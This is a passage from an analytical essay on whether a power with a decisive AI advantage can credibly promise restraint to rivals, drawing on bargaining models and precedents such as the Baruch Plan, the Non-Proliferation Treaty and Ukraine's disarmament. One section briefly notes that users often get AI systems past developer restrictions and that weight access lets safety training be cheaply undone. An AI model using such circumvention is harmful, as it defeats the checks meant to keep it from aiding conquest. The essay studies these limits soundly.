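Suppose that 25 of the leader's gain of 60 comes from that power. A leader that permanently left the arsenal alone would keep 35. The rival would lose less from the bid and have less to win back or avenge, so the value it placed on retaliation might fall from 50 to 20. It would then gain nothing on balance by retaliating, so the leader would not have to pay it to hold back. The leader would be slightly better off than if it had kept its power over the rival and paid 31.6. It would therefore still bid, but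 the rival's threat would have stopped it from gaining a decisive advantage.

Medicines are the main exception, because the leader can give them away permanently without strengthening the rival's forces, but they may be worth too little on their own. If existing designs were worth 20 to the rival, the leader would still have to offer another 10, and a rival that already had the designs would lose nothing by retaliating unless it expected further benefits. A leader that wanted to keep its full advantage would therefore have to rely largely on benefits it could withdraw. The rival would accept such benefits only while its weapons worked, or if something else bound the leader to its promises, such as computing hardware held in escrow by a third party.

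## Whether a dominant power can bind itself

A leader that promises to pay its rival next year may no longer fear the rival when the payment falls due. Suppose the leader in the running example offers to pay 30 in a year, by which time its missile defences will have cut the damage the rival can do from 100 to 20. The leader would then rather suffer 20 than pay 30. A rival that foresees this has no reason to hold back now, while it can still do damage of 100.

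Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how a commitment problem can cause war even between states that know each other's strength and aims perfectly. Two states divide a stream of benefits, and one of them is growing stronger. To keep the peace, the rising state must give the declining one at least as much as the declining one could get by fighting at once. The rising state can hand over all of this year's benefits, but it can't credibly promise to take less in later years than it could then win by force.

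Suppose the benefits are worth 1 a year and both states value next year's at 90% of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. A war destroys a fifth of it and leaves the winner with the rest. If the two are evenly matched today, fighting is worth 4 to each.

If the rising state will have a 70% chance of winning next year, it could get 5.6 by fighting then, which leaves 4.4 for the declining state. With this year's benefits included, the most the rising state can credibly offer today is 1 + 0.9 × 4.4, or about 5. The declining state prefers that to fighting. But if the chance of winning will rise to 90%, the rising state could get 7.2 by fighting next year, and the most it can credibly offer today is 1 + 0.9 × 2.8, or about 3.5. The declining state therefore attacks, although an equal split worth 5 to each would have been better for both.

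Whether peace lasts depends on how fast power shifts and how much a war would destroy. In Powell's model, when one state's chance of winning a war is set to jump from 50% to 100%, very patient states fight only if war would destroy less than a third of what is at stake. A nuclear war could destroy far more, so a nuclear-armed rival might accept even a large shift in power. But better defences would reduce the damage a later war did to the leader. A leader that could win next year without suffering any damage could not credibly promise any benefits beyond this year's.

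### The largest payment a leader would still make

Let M be the largest payment that the leader would still choose to make when it falls due. The rival believes a promise only if the amount is no more than M, and it accepts only if the amount is at least r − c. A deal therefore requires

M ≥ r − c

With better missile defences, M is 20 and the price of acceptance is 30, so the rival does not believe any promise large enough to satisfy it. It retaliates and the leader ends at −40, so the threat again fully deters a leader that foresees this from bidding. Paying part early would not help, because a rival that had already received 10 would still compare the 20 to come with the 30 it could gain by retaliating.

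M also limits how much the rival can bargain for. In the table, the rival is assumed to have half the bargaining power, so it would get 65 from a leader it trusted completely.

| M | Payment | Leader's result if it bids | Rival's result if the leader bids | Does the leader bid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | −40 | −50 | No |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | −50 | Yes |
| 45 | 45 | 15 | −35 | Yes |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | −20 | Indifferent |
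| 65 or more | 65 | −5 | −15 | No |

The leader bids only when M is at least 30 and below 60. In that range the rival trusts the leader enough to settle, but not enough to hold out for a payment that would have deterred the bid. More trust can hurt the rival. For example, if M rises from 20 to 30, the leader bids and the rival ends at −50 instead of 0. A rival that hopes to deter a bid therefore has a reason to insist beforehand that it would never trust the leader, whether or not that is true.

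Anything the leader would lose by breaking its word adds to M. If the rival's surviving weapons could do damage of 20 and the leader would also lose trade worth 15 by breaking a promise, M would be 35. The same test applies to a security guarantee, because to keep one the leader must give up whatever it would have gained by dominating the rival. In the earlier example, the power to dictate to the rival was worth 25 to the leader, so with M at 20 the leader would break a promise not to use that power.

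Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, is more optimistic than Powell. He argues that shifts in power never lead to war if states can negotiate over the sources of their power. For example, a state can accept a demilitarised zone or abandon an arms programme, so that it never becomes strong enough to want to break its word. A leader could similarly limit its missile defences to keep M above 30. This would work only if the rival could verify that the leader was complying, and if the leader accepted the limit before becoming strong enough to ignore it.

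### Four ways to pay for credibility

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties in promising not to use a decisive advantage to threaten other states' survival. The first is the power-shift problem, as with the fine that a newly rich state would barely notice. The second, the type-shift problem, is that a state's aims may change. New people may take office, or the same people may become more aggressive once domination is within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so past conduct is weak evidence of how anyone would use it, and adversaries may assume the worst.

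A state can make a promise more believable by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest sort these costs by when the state incurs them and whether its later behaviour affects them.

| Signal | When the state pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now | None | Building a military base abroad |
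| Instalment cost | Later | None | Maintaining that base |
| Reducible cost | Now | It recovers what it paid | Assets deposited with a third party |

In the model of tying hands, the leader is either restrained and gains nothing from domination, or aggressive and gains V. The rival does not know which. The leader first decides whether to make a promise that it would lose m by breaking. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, which would hurt both of them. If there is no war, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

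A restrained leader keeps the promise in any case. An aggressive leader gets V − m by breaking it and 0 by keeping it, so it keeps its word only if

m ≥ V

If domination is worth 25, a penalty of 20 is useless and a penalty of 25 is enough. With the larger penalty, the rival has nothing to fear from either kind of leader and doesn't attack. But both kinds make the promise, so the rival can't tell from it which kind it faces and has to trust the penalty.

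A promise would be more informative if only restrained leaders made it, but aggressive leaders would make it too, because the rival would then trust them and they would avoid a war. Patell and Guest find one exception, which can arise when an aggressive leader fears that leaving its advantage unused will let the rival catch up and threaten it. Suppose a preventive war would lower each side's payoff by 20. The aggressive leader would then choose war over making the promise only if the penalty was at least 45 and the danger of leaving its advantage unused was at least 20.

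Sunk costs fail even with that exception. Money spent on a gesture of goodwill is gone whatever the leader does next, so the gesture does not make domination any less attractive. It also does not reveal the leader's aims. With the same numbers, a restrained leader would spend up to 20 to avoid a preventive war, while an aggressive leader would spend up to 45, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to gain 25 from domination. Any gesture expensive enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore also deter the restrained one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader owes them however it behaves.

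Reducible costs work like tied hands, in that an aggressive leader keeps its promise if breaking it would forfeit at least as much as domination is worth. But they rely less on other people's willingness to punish a broken promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country benefited. Other governments usually punish broken promises by withholding future cooperation, which a state with a decisive advantage might not need. Patell and Guest think such a state would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant when it could have been widely admired, but probably not enough to make its promises credible.

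Domestic law could add to the penalty. If Congress demanded a say before the president uses force, a president who attacked anyway would face a political fight at home. But existing proposals do not fit the kind of attack rivals would fear most. The War Powers Consultation Act, which Congress considered in 2014 but did not pass, would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A first strike with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and take less than a day.

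A penalty that deters the present ruler may fail to deter a later one who values domination more. In the model, the rival tolerates some risk of being dominated. If it would lose 20 from a preventive war and 80 from domination, it holds back as long as it thinks the chance of domination is no more than 20/80, or one in four.

### Chips held abroad

Patell and Guest's most concrete example of a reducible cost is escrow, in which an independent third party holds assets that the leader loses if it breaks its word. In the running example, placing assets worth 10 to the leader in escrow would raise M from 20 to 30, just enough for a deal.

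If the leader got its assets back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack. Computer chips avoid this problem because their owner can use them remotely without getting them back. The leader could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and run its AI on them over the internet. If it attacked its rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. Alternatively, the leader could recover its assets a long time after its AI reached an agreed level, which would give the rival time to catch up or to negotiate a new international order.

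Choosing the size of the deposit is harder. If economic growth raised the value of domination from 25 to 250, a deposit of 25 would no longer restrain the leader. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using assets that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

The leader might also take its chips back by force. To keep the host from destroying them first, it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone. But it could also try to buy off the host, since the host would gain nothing by destroying the chips. As with Schelling's bets, dividing the chips among several hosts would make buying them off more expensive.

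### AI systems that refuse to help

Other devices, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, are meant to make domination impossible rather than to deter it. For example, a leading country could build AI systems that would refuse to help it subjugate another country.

AI developers already write model specifications, documents that set out how they intend an AI system to behave. Developers could specify that the system should respect other countries' sovereignty, as the United States has pledged to do in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, a joint statement with China. Patell and Guest compare this proposal to treaty-following AI, which would comply with international agreements as well as its operator's instructions. If an AI system followed the UN Charter, a government could not use it to plan a conquest.

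Current methods cannot guarantee that AI systems will refuse certain requests. Patell and Guest called this an unsolved technical problem in February 2026, and users have often got systems to do things that developers had tried to prevent. Anyone with access to a model's weights can also undo common forms of safety training cheaply. Developers normally guard against this by keeping the weights away from people who might misuse them, but that would not restrain the leader, which would have the weights itself.

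Even if the leader did everything it promised, the rival would struggle to confirm it. The rival would have to establish that the leader's known AI systems would refuse to help with an attack and that the leader had no secret systems that would help. Checking for secret systems might mean tracking most of the computing power in the country. The leader might resist close inspection of its known systems, since inspectors could learn how to build them.

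A third difficulty is that AI systems help to build their successors. A system that refused to plan an attack might still help to train one that would. Its developers could try to make each generation refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same restriction. But this would require controlling AI behaviour across many generations, which is harder than controlling one system. It would also make mistakes hard to correct, and a government could use the same method to lock in much worse principles than respect for sovereignty.

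A leader could instead use safeguards in AI chips to prevent its systems from having dangerous abilities. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that flexible safeguards of this kind might take several years to develop. They worry more that an AI system can help create weapons without having any obviously military ability. A system that speeds up research in physics and engineering could lead to discoveries that the leader's armed forces then use without any AI. To rule that out, the leader would have to give up much of the research that made AI valuable.

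### Weapons that only defend

Patell and Guest also consider active shields, which Drexler proposed in 1986. These are weapons with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their use in an attack. Such a weapon might stay locked until its sensors detected enemy aggression. The electronic locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation are a partial precedent, although they restrain individual officers and not the state that owns the weapon.

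The rival would have to be sure that the locks worked, that the leader could not remove them and that most of the leader's arsenal had them. Both sides would also have a reason to make the sensors give wrong readings. The leader could fake an enemy attack to unlock its weapons, and the rival could hide a real attack to keep them locked. Limits on location are simpler because the weapon only has to detect its own position. For instance, a missile could disable itself when it entered the rival's airspace.

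An interceptor that only ever shoots down incoming missiles meets the definition of a defensive weapon, but it could still leave the rival worse off because it lowers M, like the missile defences in the running example. The rival would be safer from a first strike but less able to enforce any other promise.

Under automatic degradation, detecting an attack by the leader locks or destroys some of the leader's own assets. For example, a switch could cut the power to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar structure. If any participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

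A vote of that kind prevents a false report from doing damage, but a powerful state could manipulate it. If nobody could stop the process, a rival could disable the leader's defences by faking evidence of an attack. The leader would therefore demand more certainty as the stakes rose, and the mechanism might then fail to respond to a real attack. The leader could also build new AI systems outside the arrangement. Patell and Guest suggest that building them could trigger the penalty, but this would again depend on detecting secret projects.

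They say that escrow, active shields and automatic degradation are far outside what governments now consider, and that the United States seems very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty. A leader would be most likely to accept such limits while it still feared a preventive attack. After a successful bid, it could offer to build them, but the rival would have to hold off attacking for the months or years this took, and the leader could still change its mind during that time.

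### How people judge promises from strong states

Research on coercion addresses a similar problem, because a state that gives in to a threat also relies on the other side's restraint. Pauly (2024) argues in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* that a threat works only if the target believes it can avoid punishment by complying. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on the subject, describes the resulting dilemma that what a state does to make its threats more severe and believable also makes its assurances less believable.

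Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), tested this in a survey of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan controls. China promised peaceful relations if the United States agreed and threatened to act against American forces in the region if it refused. Some participants read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some also read that China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

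Chinese superiority lowered belief in China's promise by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised belief in its threat by about 0.4. Overall, it made participants more willing to give in. A record of keeping the deal with Vietnam raised belief in the promise by about 0.35 points and made participants about 13% less willing to resist, without weakening the threat. The record helped about as much whether China was the stronger or the weaker side.

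These results suggest that a strong state can earn some trust. But the scenario involved regional superiority, and a decisive advantage might have a different effect. Cebul and his co-authors note that once a state's threats are highly credible, more power may do little to strengthen them while further weakening its assurances. A leader able to overpower everyone else would be in that position. The participants were also ordinary citizens judging a single dispute, whereas a rival government would be deciding whether to give up its last chance to retaliate.

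Cebul and colleagues cite the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck as a ruler who built a reputation for restraint. After defeating Austria, he took none of its territory, and he later signed a series of treaties to show that Germany wanted no further changes. This helped delay an alliance between France and Russia for decades, until his successors abandoned his approach. Patell and Guest's type-shift problem is that a rival cannot know who a ruler's successors will be.

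A reputation restrains a leader only if losing it would harm the leader. Takei's *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (2025) measured this loss in a survey of 1,515 American adults in May 2024. Participants read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace.

Learning of the broken commitment reduced belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, but belief in Japan's by only 0.16 points, from 3.07 to 2.91. Takei expected this difference because Americans see China as a rival and Japan as an ally whose rearmament might help them. If other countries react similarly, a leader that broke its word would lose credibility mainly with states that already distrusted it, and less with its allies.

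The penalty also looks small in practice. Participants who learned of a broken commitment were not significantly less willing to work with the Chinese or Japanese government on shared concerns. A leader that expected other states to doubt its word but keep trading with it would lose little by breaking a promise, so reputation might add only a few units to M. Takei did not test whether the prospect of such a penalty makes anyone believe a promise.

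Strong states may also offer too little. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) asks why threats against much weaker states so often fail. In his model, a state that gives in acquires a reputation for weakness, which may invite more demands. The stronger state can compensate with a side payment or by demanding less, but its military strength makes it more likely to underestimate how much the other side's reputation is worth. He illustrates this with Finland's resistance to Soviet demands in 1939. In the running example, suppose that the rival would lose 40 to later demands if it accepted. Its price would then be 70, and a leader that still thought the price was 30 might offer 50, believe that was more than enough, and suffer retaliation.

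Cebul and colleagues think weak states often resist simply because they expect the stronger state to attack them again whatever they do. They quote the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that the United States undercut its threats against Iraq before the 2003 war by refusing to promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up his weapons. Some scholars think the United States would have invaded anyway. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 demands backed by force. It includes threats that may have been insincere, because insincerity that seems obvious in hindsight may not have been clear at the time. A rival would have to judge the sincerity of the leader's offer without hindsight, and could not correct a mistake once it had lost its weapons.

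### When partial trust is enough

Hendrycks and Khoja state that countries cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. They concede that the United States would find it very hard to demonstrate restraint if adversaries were certain that it would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it against them. But they think adversaries are more likely to be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain it, and what the United States would do with it.

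A modest improvement in trust could then avert a preventive war. Suppose, as before, that the rival attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 25%. It sees a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the leader would gain one if so, and an 80% chance that the leader would then use it for domination. Multiplying these gives about 34%, so the rival attacks. If measures such as a public pledge and limits on AI systems lowered the last estimate from 80% to 55%, the total would fall to about 23% and the rival would hold back, even though it would still think a leader with a decisive advantage more likely than not to abuse it.

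The rival might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the leader's restraint would only have to last until then. Hendrycks and Khoja are less hopeful about states that cannot catch up. They think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it could neither sabotage its rivals' projects nor steal their best models. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how certain a rival would be of losing. A sudden acceleration of automated AI research, which Hendrycks and Khoja consider the most plausible path to dominance, could remove most of the uncertainty that Patell and Guest rely on.

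Powell describes how peace can fail as uncertainty disappears. In the 1930s, British officials did not know how far Hitler's ambitions went, and Britain and France made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly confident that he wanted more than it was willing to concede, which made war more likely.

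After a successful bid, the rival would know that a decisive advantage was possible and that the leader had it. Of its three questions, only the leader's intentions would remain in doubt. In the example above, the rival's estimate of the chance of domination would rise from 23% to 55%. Measures strong enough to avert a preventive war could therefore be too weak to make the leader's later offer credible.

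The leader could try to offset the rival's doubts by promising more. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 60% chance that the leader is honest and will pay what it promises, and a 40% chance that it will pay nothing. A promise of 50 is then worth 30 to the rival, which is enough. An honest leader would gain 10 by bidding and paying, and a dishonest one would gain 60.

If the rival put the chance of honesty at only 40%, the leader would have to promise 75. An honest leader would lose 15 by bidding, so it would stay out. A dishonest leader would still be tempted, but the rival could now infer that any leader that bid was dishonest, and it would retaliate whatever the leader promised. In this example, the rival's threat again deters both kinds of leader once the chance of honesty falls below one half, which is the 30 needed to buy off the rival divided by the leader's gain of 60.

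## What earlier offers by stronger powers show

No state has yet bargained from a decisive AI advantage, but stronger states have often offered weaker ones money, technology or safety in return for giving up weapons or freedom of action. The closest precedent dates from 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to share the benefits of atomic energy and put the weapon under international control.

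### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented the offer on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic activities dangerous to world security and license the rest. Under licence, countries could run research reactors, make radioactive tracers and, to some extent, generate power. In exchange, they would admit inspectors and give up any right to build atomic bombs or to veto punishments for violations.

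Baruch set out the steps in this order:

1. Countries would agree on a charter for the authority. Meanwhile the United States would release only enough information to make its proposals understandable.
2. Once countries had ratified the treaty, the authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and begin to take control of them. The United States would release more information and hand over control of its own plants in stages.
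3. When the whole system was working, with punishments in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy.

He gave no dates and left the stages to be set in the charter. The American contribution also depended on US constitutional processes and on the control system becoming "fully effective".

The survey formally covered the whole world, but the Soviet Union had more to lose from it. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call the sequence a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn Soviet secrets early and then abandon the process having given up little. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same criticism at the time. He compared the Soviet Union to a card player with only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic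 research and of its uranium deposits. In his analogy, the United States was asking to see both cards before deciding whether to keep playing.

This sequence would deter any rival that relied on its power to retaliate. If the information it revealed let the leader weaken that retaliation, the rival would lose its only means of enforcing the deal before receiving anything. Baruch saw the same problem from the leader's side, telling the commission that a country asked to give up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it".

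The plan did include one protection for the weaker side. Baruch wanted to spread the authority's dangerous plants around the world, an idea he took from an earlier American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. No single country would then hold all of them if the system collapsed. Baruch estimated that a state might build a bomb within 12 months of seizing such a plant, while starting from nothing could take several years. But the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to the authority long before it could count on any such plant.

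### The Soviet answer

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. His treaty would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy all existing bombs within three months of its taking effect. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, he wanted to consider how to enforce the ban only after it was in effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would still apply. The United States would therefore have disarmed before it had any assurance that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

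Soviet officials' main objection to Baruch's plan was that it would preserve the American atomic monopoly. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, made this objection at the General Assembly in October 1946 and warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with their own. Soviet diplomats also expected the United States to dominate the authority, because it could rely on a majority of votes. The Soviets did make a limited concession on inspection. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, according to documents discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

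In December the commission voted ten to none to adopt a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

A better order of steps might not have saved the talks. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks had several causes of failure, each sufficient on its own. By mid-1946 the American government had lost hope in international control, and both it and the Soviet Union were negotiating for propaganda. No drafting could have resolved the conflict over inspection either, since any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his state's survival.

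The United States also misjudged what the Soviet Union could gain by refusing. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to build a bomb soon. Many officials therefore expected the monopoly to last for years and saw little need to make concessions for an agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The prospect of catching up is the most important difference between the Soviet Union of 1946 and a state facing a decisive advantage, because a rival that expects to catch up in three years will demand much more than one with no such prospect.

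*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. This is a serious problem for a leader whose offer is meant to get rivals to accept such a lead. A rival may still accept terms it thinks unfair if its alternatives are worse, but in 1946 the Soviet Union had a better alternative.

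### The Marshall Plan

In June 1947, a year after Baruch's speech, the secretary of state, George Marshall, announced that the United States would help pay for Europe's recovery if the Europeans drew up a joint programme. Recipients had to commit to production targets, stable currencies and lower trade barriers, and set up an organisation to coordinate the programme. The United States kept its promise to those that joined. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018), sixteen countries eventually received about $13.3 billion, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Marshall Plan* puts at roughly $180 billion in today's money.

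The Marshall Plan did not formally exclude the Soviet Union, which badly needed capital after the war. *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (Parrish and Narinsky, 1994) uses Soviet archives to show that Moscow took the offer seriously at first. The economist Evgenii Varga advised Molotov that the United States faced a slump and had to lend abroad to keep its factories busy. He thought the United States, as the leader, would lose little by paying and a lot by refusing, so the Soviet Union might obtain credit without onerous conditions. Molotov told the governments of Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia to ask to take part, and he brought more than 100 people to the conference in Paris.

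Molotov's instructions were to accept aid only if each country submitted its own request, but Britain and France insisted on a committee that would examine every country's needs and coordinate the aid. He also wanted assurances that German recovery would not reduce the reparations owed to the Soviet Union, and did not get them. He walked out on 3 July.

On 5 July Molotov urged Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally, to attend the next conference and disrupt it. Within three days he had changed his mind and told the Czechoslovak prime minister to withdraw. Poland, another ally, stayed away too, though both governments had been eager for the money. Parrish and Narinsky conclude that Stalin came to see the plan as an attempt to draw Eastern Europe out of his control. They had no records of the Politburo's discussions, so they inferred his motives from the papers of his diplomats and advisers.

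The Soviet refusal is weak evidence that rivals turn down generous offers, because the governments making this one did not want the Soviet Union to accept. The British and French foreign ministers each told the American ambassador in Paris that they hoped for a refusal. They had issued the invitation largely to avoid trouble with the political left at home. After a breakthrough, a leader could also make an offer it wanted refused, by attaching conditions that looked reasonable to everyone except the rival.

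The episode is better evidence of how a rival judges a payment. American aid would have made the Soviet Union richer but weakened its hold on the states it relied on as a buffer against invasion. Molotov reportedly said in 1979 that the socialist countries would have become dependent on the United States and received little in return. After an AI breakthrough, a leader could offer cheap AI services to a rival and its allies. If the rival could still make its allies obey, it might refuse on behalf of all of them, as the Soviet Union did.

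### Victors that bind themselves

Western Europe accepted a great deal of American power in the same years. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) asks why weaker states would tie themselves more closely to a state that could dominate them. He argues that the winner of a major war can dominate the other states, abandon them, or turn its temporary advantage into an order that they are willing to support. To build that order, it has to convince them that it will not dominate or abandon them.

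Ikenberry's answer is strategic restraint. The winner joins institutions that limit how it can use its power, and the weaker states agree to rules that favour the winner for a long time. Both sides gain, because the winner no longer has to enforce every demand, and the others know that their losses are limited and may be temporary. His examples are the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions and NATO, which the United States helped found between 1944 and 1951. He also thinks these institutions help explain why the Soviet Union accepted a united Germany inside NATO with so little resistance. In his view, Soviet leaders could see that Western institutions made it harder for Western states to exploit Soviet weakness.

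Ikenberry argues that a larger gap in power makes such a bargain easier, because the winner has more short-term gains to trade for long-term ones and weaker states have more reason to want limits on the winner. Powell's model in the previous section implies the opposite, because a state whose power is growing quickly cannot credibly promise to keep sharing. The two conclusions are compatible only if the institutions still restrain the winner once it no longer fears anyone. Ikenberry thinks they can, especially among democracies, where agreements are harder to undo. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's work as a first step but doubts that institutions bind states in this way.

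The case of 1945 does not settle the disagreement, because the United States still needed its partners, while a leader with superintelligence might not need markets or allies. The United States wanted European markets and allies against the Soviet Union, and it would have lost both by behaving as a conqueror.

American policy has also changed since Ikenberry wrote. In *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, he told Maben (2026) that the Trump administration was trying to dismantle the order the United States had led for 80 years. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026), a July essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes withdrawals from United Nations bodies and the closure of the American foreign aid agency in 2025. Ikenberry expects many of the institutions to survive and notes that a president cannot formally leave NATO without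 Congress. But he thinks other countries will be slow to trust the next president, because they now know that American voters can bring back a unilateral policy after rejecting it once.

Eighty years is a long time for a dominant state to keep most of a bargain, and a rival that expected even twenty years of restraint might accept. But the recent reversal shows that institutions can delay a policy change without preventing it. A rival that had given up its weapons in the meantime could not respond.

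### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Aschenbrenner's proposed deal resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, stronger states promise them help with civilian nuclear technology, and every member, including the five nuclear powers, commits to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

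Few of the countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty had weapons programmes, so most gave up only the option of building nuclear weapons. They also had reasons to join that did not depend on the nuclear powers keeping their promises. A country that feared its neighbour's bomb more than it wanted its own gained as long as the neighbour joined too, and many members already had American or Soviet protection.

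The nuclear powers have largely delivered the technology. Members have obtained reactors, fuel, training and medical isotopes through the International Atomic Energy Agency and direct trade. Suppliers have withheld the most sensitive equipment, especially the kind used to enrich uranium, and some members regard this as a breach. Suppliers have good reason to keep this half of the bargain, because they earn money from the trade and can stop deliveries if a customer seems to be building a weapon.

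The record on disarmament is much weaker. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but mainly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow made agreements with each other. All five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The disarmament clause sets no deadline or penalty, so the nuclear powers can fall short of it for decades without clearly breaking it.

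The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for only 25 years, so in 1995 members without nuclear weapons could have applied pressure by agreeing to a short extension and asking to see progress before the next one. They gave up that leverage by extending the treaty indefinitely, in return for a commitment to complete a ban on nuclear tests, a stronger review process and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has never come into force, and the Middle East still has no zone free of these weapons.

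The review process has done little better. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the May 2026 conference broke down over Iran, the third in a row to deadlock over one regional dispute. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

Even so, the treaty has lasted more than half a century, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. A bargain can therefore survive when one side keeps only part of its promise, if that part is worth having and leaving would make the other side less safe. A leader in AI might likewise deliver medicines and cheap computing for decades while postponing any limit on its own power.

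### Three states that gave up leverage

Ukraine, Libya and Iran each gave up something that they might have used to deter or bargain with a stronger state.

| State | What it gave up | What it received | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | The Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory, by 1996 | Reactor fuel, aid and a promise to respect its borders | Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022 |
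| Libya | Its nuclear programme and chemical weapons, from late 2003 | Relief from sanctions and normal diplomatic relations | NATO air strikes helped rebels to overthrow its ruler in 2011 |
| Iran | Most of its centrifuges and enriched uranium, by early 2016 | Relief from sanctions | The United States left the agreement in 2018 and bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 |

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, including about 1,900 strategic warheads. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine could not have used the weapons without a long and expensive effort to take control of them. Its economy was also collapsing, and it wanted recognition and money from the West. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against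 it.

Ukraine received the fuel and aid, and its borders stayed intact for almost twenty years. Russia then broke its promise, but the United States and Britain had never promised to fight if it did. American negotiators had insisted on the word "assurances" instead of "guarantees" in the English text. The memorandum obliged the signatories to seek help from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Both countries have since sent Ukraine large amounts of military aid. In talks about ending the war in late 2025, Ukraine asked for legally binding guarantees that the US Congress would approve.

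Historians can only guess whether keeping the warheads would have prevented the invasion. Russia might then have attacked in the 1990s to recover them, and the West might have treated Ukraine as an outcast. But the case shows that a strong state can deliver all the material compensation it promised and still break its promise not to use force after the weaker state has given up its weapons.

In December 2003, after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that he would abandon his nuclear and chemical weapons programs. Scholars disagree about how much he was motivated by fear of an invasion like that of Iraq and how much by a desire to end sanctions. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Libyan officials complained that the rewards were small and slow, but the United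 States and Britain delivered most of what they had publicly offered.

They had made no public promise to protect Gaddafi from his own people. When he used force against an uprising in 2011, the Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians, and NATO's air campaign continued until rebels had captured and killed him. Libya has not recovered, and The Ideas Letter's *Power without Ideology* mentions that violence is still regular there. The intervention may not have broken any written commitment, but it took away the main thing a ruler in Gaddafi's position wants from a deal. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's government called Libya's disarmament a trick to make the country easier to attack.

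Libya's programme was years away from producing a bomb in 2003. Gaddafi therefore gave up the chance of a deterrent rather than a working one, and nobody knows whether he would have finished it by 2011.

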